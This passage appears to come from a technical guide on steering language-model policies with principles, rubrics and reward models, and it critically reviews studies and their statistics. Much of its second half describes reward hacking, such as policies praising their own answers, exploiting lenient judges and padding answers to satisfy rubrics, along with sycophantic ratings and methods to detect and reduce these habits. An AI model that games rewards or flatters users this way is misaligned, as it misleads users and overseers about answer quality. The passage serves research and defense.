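Suppose the two answers start out equally likely, $\beta$ is 0.5, and the reward model scores the short answer 1 point higher than the other under the brevity principle and 1 point lower under the thoroughness principle. Counting only these two answers, the bot gives the short one 88% of the time and the research assistant gives it 12% of the time.

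Suppose the reward model also adds 0.8 points to long answers whatever the principle. The differences become 0.2 and −1.8, so the bot gives the short answer only 60% of the time and the research assistant gives it 3% of the time. The gap between the policies' log odds is still 4, because the bias is the same under both principles and cancels in the comparison. The policies can differ by as much as intended while the bot still sends six paragraphs to 40% of its customers, so the company has to compare each policy with its own target as well as with the other policies.

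### SALMON's helpful, harmless and honest policies

Sun and colleagues tested this kind of steering in 2023. They wrote one set of principles for honesty and one for harmlessness, and used SALMON's usual reinforcement learning principles as the set for helpfulness. They trained a separate policy with each set, starting from the base Llama 2 70B model and running 20 to 50 steps of reinforcement learning. They skipped the distillation stage because the base model already scored well on the test they planned to use.

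In that test, HHH Eval, a model chooses the better of two answers. The test has 221 questions in four categories. The table shows the share of questions each model got right and, in brackets, the number of correct answers that share implies.

| Category (questions) | Base model | Helpful principles | Harmless principles | Honest principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (58) | 0.91 (53) | 0.88 (51) | 0.93 (54) | 0.91 (53) |
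| Helpful (59) | 0.90 (53) | 0.92 (54) | 0.86 (51) | 0.92 (54) |
| Honest (61) | 0.77 (47) | 0.77 (47) | 0.79 (48) | 0.80 (49) |
| Other (43) | 0.88 (38) | 0.77 (33) | 0.77 (33) | 0.88 (38) |
| All (221) | 0.86 (191) | 0.84 (185) | 0.84 (186) | 0.88 (194) |

Each set of principles raised the score it was meant to raise, but the gains were tiny. With the harmlessness principles, the policy got one more harmlessness question right and two fewer helpfulness questions right. The helpfulness principles had the reverse effect. With the honesty principles, the policy got two more honesty questions right.

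None of these gains exceeds sampling error. Both models answer the same questions, so only the questions on which they differ help show whether training had an effect. If it had none, each difference would be equally likely to favour either model. Five differences all favouring the same model would then occur by chance about 6% of the time, and six about 3%, so a result needs at least six to fall below the usual 5% threshold. The base model missed only five of the 58 harmless questions, so even a perfect score would not have been clear evidence that the harmless principles worked.

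A fairer test of steering compares two trained policies. The policy with helpful principles got three more helpful questions right than the policy with harmless principles, and three fewer harmless ones. These six differences, all in the expected direction, would just pass the significance threshold if the two policies agreed on every other question in both categories, which is unlikely. The table is therefore weak evidence that the principles steered the policy, and it gives little indication of how strongly.

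The largest change was an unintended drop in the "Other" category, where scores fell by five questions under both the helpful and the harmless principles. This could still be chance, since two policies trained from the same model may show the same random variation. But the total score also fell below the base model's under both sets, so a company that checked only the targeted category would have missed the larger change.

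The harmless policy also scored below ChatGPT and the Llama 2 chat model, which both reached 0.95. Sun and colleagues suggest that the training prompts may be partly responsible, because they came from ordinary conversations users had shared, not from attempts to elicit harmful answers. A principle can affect training only on prompts where the responses differ in how well they follow it. A company that writes a strict rule for medical doses, for example, has to include dosing questions in its training prompts, or the rule will rarely affect the reward.

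HHH Eval is also an indirect measure, because it records which of two finished answers a policy picks, while reinforcement learning changes what the policy writes. In a separate demonstration that did examine written answers, Sun and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each question from the distilled model and had the reward model choose the best under helpful, harmless or honest principles. This needs no policy training, so a company could preview a new principle within hours, but serving customers this way would require generating 64 answers for every one sent. Sun and colleagues picked the questions by hand, so the demonstration illustrates the method but does not measure how well it works.

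### An attempt to reduce false refusals

Safety training can make a model refuse requests that it should answer, and the Llama 2 chat model was known for this. Sun and colleagues tried to correct it by changing only the principles. They removed the safety principles, kept the helpfulness principles, and trained the 70-billion-parameter chat model for another 100 steps.

They then evaluated it on MT-Bench, where its score rose from 6.88 to 6.95. The score on opening questions went from 7.04 to 7.17, and the score on follow-ups from 6.73 to 6.72. MT-Bench has 80 conversations, so if the change in score had a standard deviation of one point across conversations, the standard error would be 0.11, which is larger than the overall gain.

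Even a clear gain on MT-Bench would not have shown that false refusals fell, because the benchmark contains ordinary requests that a chat model has little reason to refuse. Sun and colleagues say their method is proven to reduce false refusals, but they don't report a refusal rate before or after training. They also don't report testing whether the model became more willing to help with harmful requests, which is the obvious risk of deleting the safety principles. A proper evaluation needs both harmless requests that look dangerous and similar-looking requests that are dangerous, because a model that answers everything would score perfectly on the harmless ones alone.

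### One safety principle and 2,000 prompts

Yu and colleagues used a test of that kind, XSTest, when they tried out the reward model RewardAnything on a policy, Qwen3-8B. XSTest has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 matched unsafe prompts. The researchers wanted the policy to refuse harmful requests, stop refusing harmless ones, and make its remaining refusals gentle, with an alternative for the user. They wrote these goals, and which of them took priority, into a single principle that was not among the 200 used to train and test RewardAnything.

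RewardAnything took 2,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, and discarded the preference labels. For each prompt, the policy wrote a group of responses, the paper's reward model scored them against the principle, and GRPO made the higher-scoring ones more likely. The reward model scores a whole group in one call. A reward model that compares two responses at a time would need 45 calls to compare every pair in a group of ten, which would be slow because the policy needs rewards at every training step.

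For comparison, Yu and colleagues trained a second policy in the same way on the same prompts, but used a Skywork reward model trained on ordinary preference data. That reward model had one of the highest safety scores on RM-Bench.

The policy trained on the principle refused slightly fewer of XSTest's safe prompts than the original Qwen3-8B or the policy trained on Skywork's rewards. It still refused most of the unsafe prompts, and more of those refusals used sympathetic wording and offered an alternative. In MT-Bench comparisons, GPT-4.1 chose this policy's answers over those of both other models by a wide margin.

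The change in refusal style is the best evidence of steering, because the principle specified that style and the Skywork reward model had no information that it was wanted. The reduction in false refusals is less certain, because a single safe prompt changes the rate by 0.4 points and a slight reduction may reflect only a few prompts. The MT-Bench result is also uncertain, because GPT-4.1 was one of the four judges whose rankings trained RewardAnything, so the policy may have learned GPT-4.1's preferences along with the principle.

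The comparison with Skywork also favours the principle from the start, because only the policy trained with the principle was rewarded for the behaviour being tested. It shows that a stated goal works better than a general reward model that lacks the goal. A company choosing between principles and labels would want a comparison with a reward model trained on human labels for this behaviour. It would also want to know how the original Qwen3-8B behaves with the principle in its system prompt, which requires no training.

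The new condition needed no preference data of its own, but RewardAnything had already learned from model-labelled rankings equivalent to 173,000 pairs. That training is shared across conditions, so each additional one needs a principle, some prompts and a training run.

### Turning Claude's constitution into weights

By rewording a principle, the company can put safety above brevity, but it can't finely control how much the policy changes, for example by asking for 20% more caution. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) replaced the single text with many separately weighted criteria.

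Claude Opus 4.7 divided Anthropic's published constitution for Claude into sections and turned each into rubric items. Several rounds of revision produced 329 items, about 60% of them on avoiding harm or being helpful. Each item scores one behaviour on its own scale, and a higher score always means more of that behaviour. An item on political balance was split into two, one for how fully a response develops left-leaning arguments and one for how fully it develops right-leaning arguments. A single balance score would have been the same for a response that argued both sides well and one that argued neither.

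Many items hardly ever varied in the experiments, so Gaebler and colleagues kept 89. If $g_i(x,y)$ is a response's score on item $i$ and $w_i$ is the item's weight, the reward is

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{89} w_i\,g_i(x,y).$$

The starting weights were fitted to rankings made by the model that was about to be trained. It read the full constitution and ranked several responses to a prompt by repeatedly picking the best of those that remained. The fit treated a response's chance of being picked at each step as proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$, which reduces to the Bradley–Terry model when there are two responses.

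Gaebler and colleagues steered a policy by changing only a few of the reward weights. For each of 1,000 training prompts on a subject, they chose the response with the highest reward from a fixed pool, then fine-tuned the model on the chosen responses. Gemma 3 12B made about 2.35 million item grades in these experiments, more than the million labels that 200 conditions would take. But it graded each response only once, and each new setting of the weights reuses those grades and needs no new labels.

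The laptop question shows how a change in weight affects the training data. Suppose the short answer scores 3 for concision and 2 for detail, and the long answer scores 0 and 4. With both weights at 1, the short answer wins by 5 to 4. If the research assistant's weight for concision is 0.5, the long answer wins by 4 to 3.5. The result switches at a concision weight of two-thirds, so a change in weight affects this example only if it crosses that value. Other questions switch at other values, so across 1,000 prompts the mix of short and long answers can change gradually.

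When the targeted item had infinite weight, Gaebler and colleagues chose the responses that did best on that item and used the remaining weights only to break ties.

### What moved when the weights changed

Gaebler and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and gpt-oss-20b, with a separate fine-tuned version for every setting. In one experiment they added to the reward

$$\frac{b}{2}\,\sigma\,\big(g_{\text{right}}-g_{\text{left}}\big),$$

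where $b$ is the steering setting and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the original reward across the candidate responses. At $b=1$, a one-point lead for conservative argument over liberal argument is worth half a standard deviation. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, judged which side of American politics would like each answer better.

As $b$ rose, all three models gave more conservative answers, even on subjects absent from training, including abortion, guns and climate. Gemma and Qwen reached or passed both ends of the range that Gaebler and colleagues found among existing models. These results are much stronger evidence of steering than the HHH Eval scores, because they cover several settings and three models, and the judge evaluated answers the policies had written themselves.

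Raising the weight on helpfulness made the models do more of what users asked, even when the request was harmful, and so made them more harmful. This was partly because Gaebler and colleagues kept only requests for which the more helpful of two existing responses was also the less safe one, so a policy could rarely improve on one count without getting worse on the other. The experiment shows that changing the weight moves a policy along this trade-off, but it does not measure how much harm a company would add by rewarding helpfulness on ordinary questions, such as those about laptops.

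They also varied the political and helpfulness weights together to see whether each affected the other's target. Changing the political weight left harmfulness fairly stable. Increasing the helpfulness weight mostly kept the models in the same political order but made some of them more liberal, especially Gemma when the conservative weight was high.

General abilities held up reasonably well. Scores on 200 questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge, varied little between settings. On 200 prompts from IFEval, fine-tuned versions of Gemma generally scored higher than the original model, while fine-tuned versions of Qwen and gpt-oss-20b generally scored lower than their originals. This pattern appeared at every setting, so it was probably caused by fine-tuning rather than by any particular weight. The company would therefore need to compare a steered policy with another fine-tuned policy as well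 as with the original model.

The evidence has limits that matter for 200 conditions. Gaebler and colleagues steered only a few of the 89 items, trained each setting once, and did not have people rate the resulting policies. The candidate responses on political topics had also been written with instructions to argue one side strongly and the other weakly, so the pool contained the behaviour that the weights were meant to select. A company would likewise need both good short answers and good long ones in its pool, because no weight on concision will produce a policy that writes two sentences if every candidate has six paragraphs.

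### An unwanted weight and a missing one

A further experiment shows an advantage of weights that people can read. Gaebler and colleagues asked each model to rate poems and mathematical solutions out of five after a user said they liked or disliked the work. A model that flatters users rates the same work higher when the user likes it.

Claude's constitution discourages sycophancy, yet when Gemma ranked responses with the whole constitution in its prompt, the sycophancy weight fitted to its rankings was positive. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for gpt-oss-20b. Nobody could have found Gemma's problem by reading the weights of an ordinary reward model trained on its choices. Here, Gaebler and colleagues could see that the weight had the wrong sign and change it. Penalising sycophancy greatly reduced the gap in ratings for all three models, including on written arguments, which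 the researchers had kept out of training.

Penalising agreement alone could teach the model to contradict its users, so Gaebler and colleagues also penalised moving away from the user's opinion to appear independent. To score both, the grader removed the user's opinion from the request, obtained a fresh answer and compared it with the original. Some of the gap remained even under the strongest penalty. The researchers attributed this partly to grading errors, since a flattering response can still be selected under a heavy penalty if the grader has scored it as neutral.

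Separate rubric items also limit what a reward model can learn from bad labels. Gaebler and colleagues flipped a growing share of preferences about which job to recommend to a person, so that they favoured gender stereotypes. Policies trained with ordinary reward models recommended stereotypical jobs more often as the share grew, while those trained with the rubric changed little. The rubric has an item for treating people differently by sex, but none for which sex benefits, so the weights on its items could not easily express the stereotype.

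The same restriction applies to things the company wants. If no rubric item records whether an answer includes the right warning for a drug, labels from a specialist cannot directly train the reward to favour answers with that warning, however many there are. A reward model that reads free text may be able to apply a new sentence about the warning, but with a fixed rubric, someone has to write the missing item and grade the candidates on it before its weight can affect the reward.

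### Training one policy to read its condition

Most chat models already accept a condition at run time through the system prompt. Further training is meant to make them follow conditions they would otherwise ignore or apply too weakly.

*Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization* (Lee and colleagues, 2024) trained Janus, a 7-billion-parameter model, to follow values written in the system message. The dataset paired 65,000 user instructions with about 192,000 system messages, each describing a combination of values. Each instruction had roughly three system messages, so the model could not infer the wanted behaviour from the instruction alone. The variety should also help it follow conditions that were absent from training.

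*Controllable Safety Alignment* (2024) applied the idea to safety rules. Its model reads a description of what is allowed in a given deployment, which authorised users can edit without retraining. Each response gets a helpfulness score between 0 and 1, which is made negative if the description forbids the response. A useful answer therefore scores close to 1 if it is allowed and close to −1 if it is forbidden, while an unhelpful refusal scores about 0. This suits the company's medical condition because neither refusing every question nor answering every question gets a good average score.

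The reward model matters even more for a conditional policy than for separate policies. If it ranks two responses the same way under opposite conditions, training doesn't reward the policy for using the condition on that prompt. Before training the policy, the company can count how often the reward model's ranking reverses on pairs where it should.

Retraining a conditional policy can also change any of the 200 behaviours, even if the company has changed only the bot's principle, so it has to test them all again. If the bot had a separate policy, retraining it would leave the research assistant unchanged. At 50 answers per condition, a judge would have to check 10,000 answers, which would cost $100 at a cent each. Choosing what to check is harder. The company should put the same questions to the policy under several conditions and have the judge score every answer against each condition's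 principle. An answer written for the bot should score well on the bot's principle and worse on the research assistant's. If the two sets of answers score alike, the condition is not changing the policy's behaviour, even if the average quality is high.

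## Reward hacking under written principles

Reinforcement learning reinforces any behaviour that raises the reward, even when it makes the answers worse. In RLHF, developers deal with this reward hacking by collecting new human comparisons of the policy's latest answers and updating the reward model. Sun and colleagues claim that an instructable reward model makes these new labels unnecessary. The developer describes the unwanted behaviour in a sentence, adds the sentence to the principles and keeps the same reward model.

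### Three bad habits and the principles against them

In early experiments with SALMON, Sun and colleagues noticed three behaviours that seemed to raise the policy's reward without improving its answers. The policy offered high-level advice when the user needed a concrete solution. It praised its own answers, which distorted the reward model's scores. It also gave unrequested instruction, for example by solving a maths problem and then adding a similar one. On the laptop question, these behaviours might produce a recommendation to "adopt good charging habits", a closing line about how thorough the answer is, and an unrequested lesson on phone batteries.

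Sun and colleagues wrote one principle against each habit and added it to the reward model's input alongside the principles drawn for the prompt. The one against self-praise is "The AI should avoid commenting its own response". They call these additions markedly effective, but their figures measure how the reward model did on a test, not how often the habits appear in a policy's answers.

The test takes helpfulness pairs from HH-RLHF and adds a few sentences praising one response as helpful, accurate, safe and detailed. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each model agreed with the human label. Several models scored far below 50%, so the praise was evidently added to the response that people had rejected.

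| Model | Ordinary pairs | Pairs with self-praise |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model after human preferences only | 71.8 | 56.3 |
| Final reward model, helpful principles | 72.1 | 17.3 |
| Final reward model, principles against the habits | 69.8 | 89.8 |
| Judge, asked for the more helpful | 68.4 | 20.0 |

Changing the principles raised accuracy from 17.3% to 89.8% without new labels or retraining the reward model. Accuracy on ordinary pairs was 2.3 points lower, a small drop that the change may have caused.

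In this test only the rejected response contains the added praise, so a model that penalised those sentences and ignored everything else would score 100%. The patched model's 89.8% therefore does not mean that it judges answers better than it did before anyone added praise. A stricter test would add the same praise to both responses, and a good patch should then bring accuracy back to about 70%.

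Training the reward model to follow principles seems to have made it more vulnerable to self-praise. Without the patch, the instructable model was much easier to fool than the model trained only on human preferences, which still chose the right response more often than not. The synthetic comparisons probably passed on a weakness of the judge, which scored 20.0% when prompted directly. The principles may also have contributed, because the self-praise describes the same qualities that the principles require.

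Someone also had to notice the habit before anyone could write a principle against it. Sun and colleagues did this by reading outputs, and they suggest that a language model might do it in future. Reading a few hundred answers takes much less work than collecting thousands of labels. But a written principle covers only what its author has noticed, whereas labellers can penalise a habit that nobody has identified, because a person who dislikes boasting will choose the other answer.

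### When the judge gives credit by mistake

A policy can exploit a rubric in two ways. The judge may credit a criterion that the answer does not meet, or the judge may apply every criterion correctly but the rubric omits something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments designed to separate these failures.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that a judge considered met:

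$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,g_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds it met and 0 otherwise. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded a sample of answers against the same rubrics. The panel had no influence on training, and any gap between its scores and the judge's reflects how they applied the criteria.

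Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the judge had newly credited since the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members rejected:

$$E_t = \frac{\sum_{c \in B_t} w_c}{\sum_{c \in A_t} w_c}.$$

Here $A_t$ is the set of criteria, across the sampled prompts, that the judge newly credited at check $t$. $B_t$ is the subset that the whole panel rejected, and $w_c$ is the weight of criterion $c$. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, most of the new credit was for things that were not in the policy's answers. With GPT-OSS-120B, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited GPT-4o-mini about as much as the 7-billion-parameter one.

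An audit before training would have shown little of this difference. On answers that medical experts had graded, GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 on macro-F1, a measure that averages performance on passes and fails. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2, and the panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9. GPT-4o-mini was only about four points behind judges that were much harder to exploit. Reinforcement learning shifts the policy towards answers that the judge gets wrong more often than the existing answers an audit samples.

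The mistakes were of three main types, in roughly equal shares. Suppose a criterion for the company's dosing condition is "states the maximum daily dose and explains the danger of exceeding it". A judge might credit an answer that gives the dose but not the danger. It might count advice to follow the label as stating the dose, or credit a general paragraph about overdoses because the topic is right. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. The company could reduce the first type by splitting the criterion in two.

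### When the rubric leaves out what matters

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer. In the laptop example, the two-sentence answer is accurate. The six-paragraph answer covers more but recommends fully draining the battery every week, which wears out a lithium-ion battery faster. Suppose a model writes the following rubric for the laptop question.

| Criterion | Weight | Two sentences | Six paragraphs |
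|---|---|---|---|
| Says that a battery ages faster at full charge | 3 | Met | Met |
| Recommends a charge limit | 3 | Met | Met |
| Explains the effect of heat | 2 | Not met | Met |
| Says when to have the battery checked | 1 | Not met | Met |
| Contains no false statements | 1 | Met | Not met |
| Score | | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The longer, less accurate answer wins even though the judge has made no mistakes. If the judge had missed the false advice, that answer would have scored 1.0. To reverse the result with a correct judge, the company would have to raise the weight on accuracy above 3, a quarter of the new total. Even then, a second false statement would not lower the score further, because the answer has already failed the accuracy criterion. The company could instead require an answer to pass the accuracy criterion before it earns any other points, though this would work only if the judge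 caught the errors.

The rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues used were similarly lopsided. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the share of criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% in the first group and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% in the second. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

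The panel then compared the trained policy's answers with the original model's. With the rubric, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model on 78.4%. The three judges also rated both models from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
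| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The judges without the rubric still had detailed instructions to consider conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter accurate answer. The reversal therefore partly reflects a difference between two sets of written criteria, and people might have valued completeness more than these judges did. The fall in factual correctness is harder to explain this way. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel's judgments on individual criteria against those of human experts, but models made all the overall comparisons.

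### Planting a bias to see when hacking starts

Outside an experiment, a judge has several biases at once and nobody knows an answer's true quality, so it is hard to tell when hacking began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, model the judge's score as

$$J(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \varepsilon,$$

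where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's true quality, $B$ is the combined effect of the judge's biases and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the average of $B$ while true quality stays flat or falls.

The experiment deliberately added a bias to the reward to make its effect visible. One judge scored each answer against the rubric. A second judge checked for one feature, such as self-praise, and added a bonus of 0.5 if it was present. Under the ideal-policy formula from the discussion of steering, a bonus of $\alpha$ multiplies the odds of using the feature by $e^{\alpha/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. With $\alpha = 0.5$, that is a factor of 2.7 when $\beta$ is 0.5 and 148 when $\beta$ is 0.1. A small bias can therefore dominate a policy when the KL penalty is weak, if training finds it.

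Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on instruction following and on health questions, with a reward bonus for particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a fixed layout. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs, at very different times. On health questions, the model began exploiting the bonus for blessings at about step 68 and the one for self-praise at about step 460. Features that tended to occur in good answers early in training spread soonest, while self-praise was at first more common in poor answers. A run that shows no self-praise in its first 200 steps may therefore still develop it later.

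Self-praise also did the most damage. The original model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded with physicians' rubrics. Training without the bonus raised the score to 47.4, while training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Such damage may not show up on general benchmarks. After training on instruction following, the self-praising model scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, and the model trained without the bonus scored 8.5.

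The researchers then built an agent to find when hacking began from the training logs. It could read the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but had no information about the planted bias. The agent compared early and late answers, proposed a shortcut, counted how often it occurred and narrowed down when it began to spread. The best version's estimates were off by an average of 20 steps across the six runs. General coding agents also found the hacking, but their average errors ranged from 33 to 70 steps. Two simpler monitors that examined each step on its own missed the hacking in three of the six runs.

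All six runs in this comparison contained hacking, so the results do not show how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a run without hacking. Each run also had a single planted bias, and a mixture of naturally occurring biases would be harder to trace. However, the logs contain enough information to find some kinds of hacking without new human labels.

### Generated rubrics that reward a false answer

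Models increasingly write rubrics as well as apply them, and a generated rubric can require a false claim. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 169 tasks that push the answering model toward a conclusion the supplied documents can't support, so an honest answer has to say that the support is missing. Each task has a certificate that lists the claims an answer may and may not make. The model writing the rubric does not see the certificate.

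One task asks for a single definitive probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence about hospital patients. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that treated the lack of trials as evidence of no effect, giving 20 of its 100 points for answering "0.0%" on prevention and another 15 for avoiding any language of uncertainty. An answer that asserted 0.0% scored 100, while an honest answer explaining that nobody could derive the probability scored 36.

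To measure how common such failures are, Qin and colleagues gave each rubric to Claude Opus 5 and asked it to write a high-scoring answer, honest or not. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored this attack and a prepared honest answer against the rubric. A rubric counted as exploited if the attack scored at least as high as the honest answer and another call to Opus 5 found that the attack violated the certificate.

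Across 150 tasks, rubrics from eleven models were exploited from 8% of the time (Opus 5) to 26% (GPT-5.4-mini). On 45 tasks chosen for their difficulty, the range was 36% to 98%. Rubrics based directly on the certificates were never exploited on those 45 tasks, so a suitable rubric was possible, though the same certificates also defined success. A crude rubric that required only a decisive, well-cited answer was exploited 64% of the time, and rubrics from seven of the eleven models were exploited at least as often. Qin and colleagues suggest that an attacker can learn from specific criteria exactly which false claim to make.

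Adding a general instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence reduced the rate on the difficult tasks from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5. With 45 tasks, chance could easily explain the reductions for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the one for Sonnet 5.

Exploitation rates also depend heavily on which model checks for violations. With the same rubrics, attacks and scores, the rate was 33.3% when Opus 5 did the checking, 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol. There is no independent set of human labels to show which rate is most accurate. One benchmark author rated 40 answers without seeing Opus 5's verdicts and agreed with it on 38, but that is a small check by someone involved in the project.

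The rubrics did better without an attacker. In a test on 18 difficult tasks, an ordinary model wrote five answers to each task without seeing the rubric, and the judge picked the one that scored highest. Five tasks had no honest answer to pick, but the judge picked an honest answer for all of the other 13. Generated rubrics can therefore be useful for selecting among ordinary answers even if a determined search can exploit them. Reinforcement learning lies between these tests, since the policy does not read the rubric but has thousands of chances to find what the rubric rewards.

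The company's dosing condition has the same weakness. If a parent asks for a child's dose without giving the child's weight, a generated rubric might award points for giving a specific number. The company should state in its principle that the better response asks for any necessary fact that is missing, and it should include questions like this in its test cases.

### Dropping criteria at random

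Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, propose a remedy that adds almost no overhead to training. At each step, the method removes a random part of each rubric from the reward but keeps at least three criteria. It scores all the answers to a prompt at that step on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A policy that has learned to satisfy "well organised" with a standard set of headings earns no credit for them under that criterion when it is removed.

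On average, removing criteria does not change which answer the reward favours. Let $\delta_k$ be an answer's lead over the group average on criterion $k$, so its total lead is $u = \sum_k w_k\delta_k$. If each criterion is dropped independently with probability $f$, the lead $\tilde{u}$ on the remaining criteria has

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{u}] = (1-f)\,u, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\tilde{u}) = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2.$$

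Suppose one answer leads by 3 points on a single criterion and another leads by 1 point on each of three. At $f = 0.5$, both have an average lead of 1.5, but the standard deviation is 1.5 for the first and 0.87 for the second, so the reward for relying on one criterion is less dependable. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proven explanation of their results.

They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the models' answers to medical and science benchmarks that were not in the training data. The table gives the average score Claude assigned late in training, from steps 400 to 600. The last column gives the best score the run without dropout reached at any point.

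| Model and subject | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped | Best without dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 31.2 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 | 67.5 |
| 4B, medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 27.9 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 | 63.2 |
| 1.7B, medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 19.8 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 | 50.3 |

Dropout helped by up to 7 points, but scores still declined. In the 8B science run, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. In every row, stopping the ordinary run at its best point would have given a higher score than training to the end with dropout. The scores in the last column are somewhat too high because each is the highest of many noisy scores, but the science gaps are too large for this to explain them fully. A company can combine dropout, which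 requires no extra judge calls, with early stopping, which requires a better judge to find the peak.

Too much dropout removed the benefit. In the 8B medical runs, dropping 60% of the criteria left the late score half a point below the run without dropout. POW3R, a method that gives more weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differ most, scored even lower, at 27.0, possibly because it concentrates the reward on the criteria that the policy is learning to exploit.

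Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If "well organised" and "clearly structured" are separate criteria, dropping each half the time removes both only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues' Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit, so both disappear half the time. This improved the late scores further at every model size and in both subjects.

Dropout can't add a penalty that the rubric lacks, so the company still has to give false statements enough weight. In the laptop rubric, there are ten ways to drop two of the five criteria. The inaccurate six-paragraph answer wins in seven of them, the two answers tie in two, and the accurate one wins in one.

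### Paying for a stronger judge

Stronger judges have a larger measured effect. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, the exploitation rate ended at 65% with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and never exceeded 21% with GPT-OSS-120B. Overall quality, rated without the rubric, fell by 2.26 points with the weaker judge and 0.95 with the stronger one. In the science runs, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. The stronger judge fixed much of the problem, but the trained policy was still no better than the original because the rubrics left out too much.

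The benefit of choosing a judge from another model family is less clear. These runs compared a weaker and a stronger judge, both from a different family than the policy, so they did not test this. Mahmoud and colleagues and Yang and colleagues used models from other families mainly to check the training judge. Such checks can expose errors peculiar to one model, but judges from different companies can still share mistakes.

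The price depends on how often the company uses the strong judge. Yang and colleagues list GPT-4o-mini at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at $3 and $15. If one grading uses 3,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, it costs about 0.1 cents with GPT-4o-mini and 2.4 cents with Claude. A run of 600 steps, each with 128 prompts and 16 answers per prompt, needs about 1.2 million gradings, which would cost about $1,300 with the cheap judge and $29,500 with the strong one. If the company trains with the cheap judge and uses the strong one to grade 300 answers every 25 steps, the checks add about $170.

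Mahmoud and colleagues also found a stopping signal that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less likely the same policy was to write them without the rubric. This difference estimates the forward KL that context distillation minimises. It shrank during training, and in all four main runs it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The weak judge's scores peaked at or near the end of training, so they were not useful for deciding when to stop.

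Reinforcement learning seems to have been a poor way to teach these criteria in the same experiment. The panel gave the untrained model 0.75 on the medical questions when the rubric was in its prompt, while the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini never scored above 0.38 without the rubric. A developer could therefore distil answers written with the rubric in the prompt, though the distilled model would inherit any omissions in the rubric.

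### Reading answers during training

The evidence for human spot checks is mostly indirect. Sun and colleagues found SALMON's three habits by reading outputs, but did not compare training runs with and without regular checks. None of the 2026 experiments described here measured the effect of these checks either.

Probability gives a rough idea of the cost. If a habit appears in a share $q$ of answers, reading $n$ random answers will turn up at least one example with probability

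$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

If a habit appears in 5% of answers, reading 60 of them gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The company would need to read about 300 to have the same chance of seeing a habit that appears in 1%. At a minute each, 60 answers take an hour. Reading 60 answers at each of 24 checks for 200 conditions would mean reading 288,000 answers, which gives up much of the saving from synthetic labels. Checking 20 groups of similar conditions four times each would mean reading 4,800.

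The company can make this reading more useful by choosing some of the answers instead of sampling them all at random. Good candidates are answers whose scores have risen fastest and answers on which the training judge and a stronger judge disagree. Readers should also compare early and late answers to the same prompt, because a stock phrase that looks harmless in one answer may be obvious across twenty. The random sample is still needed to estimate how common a habit is.

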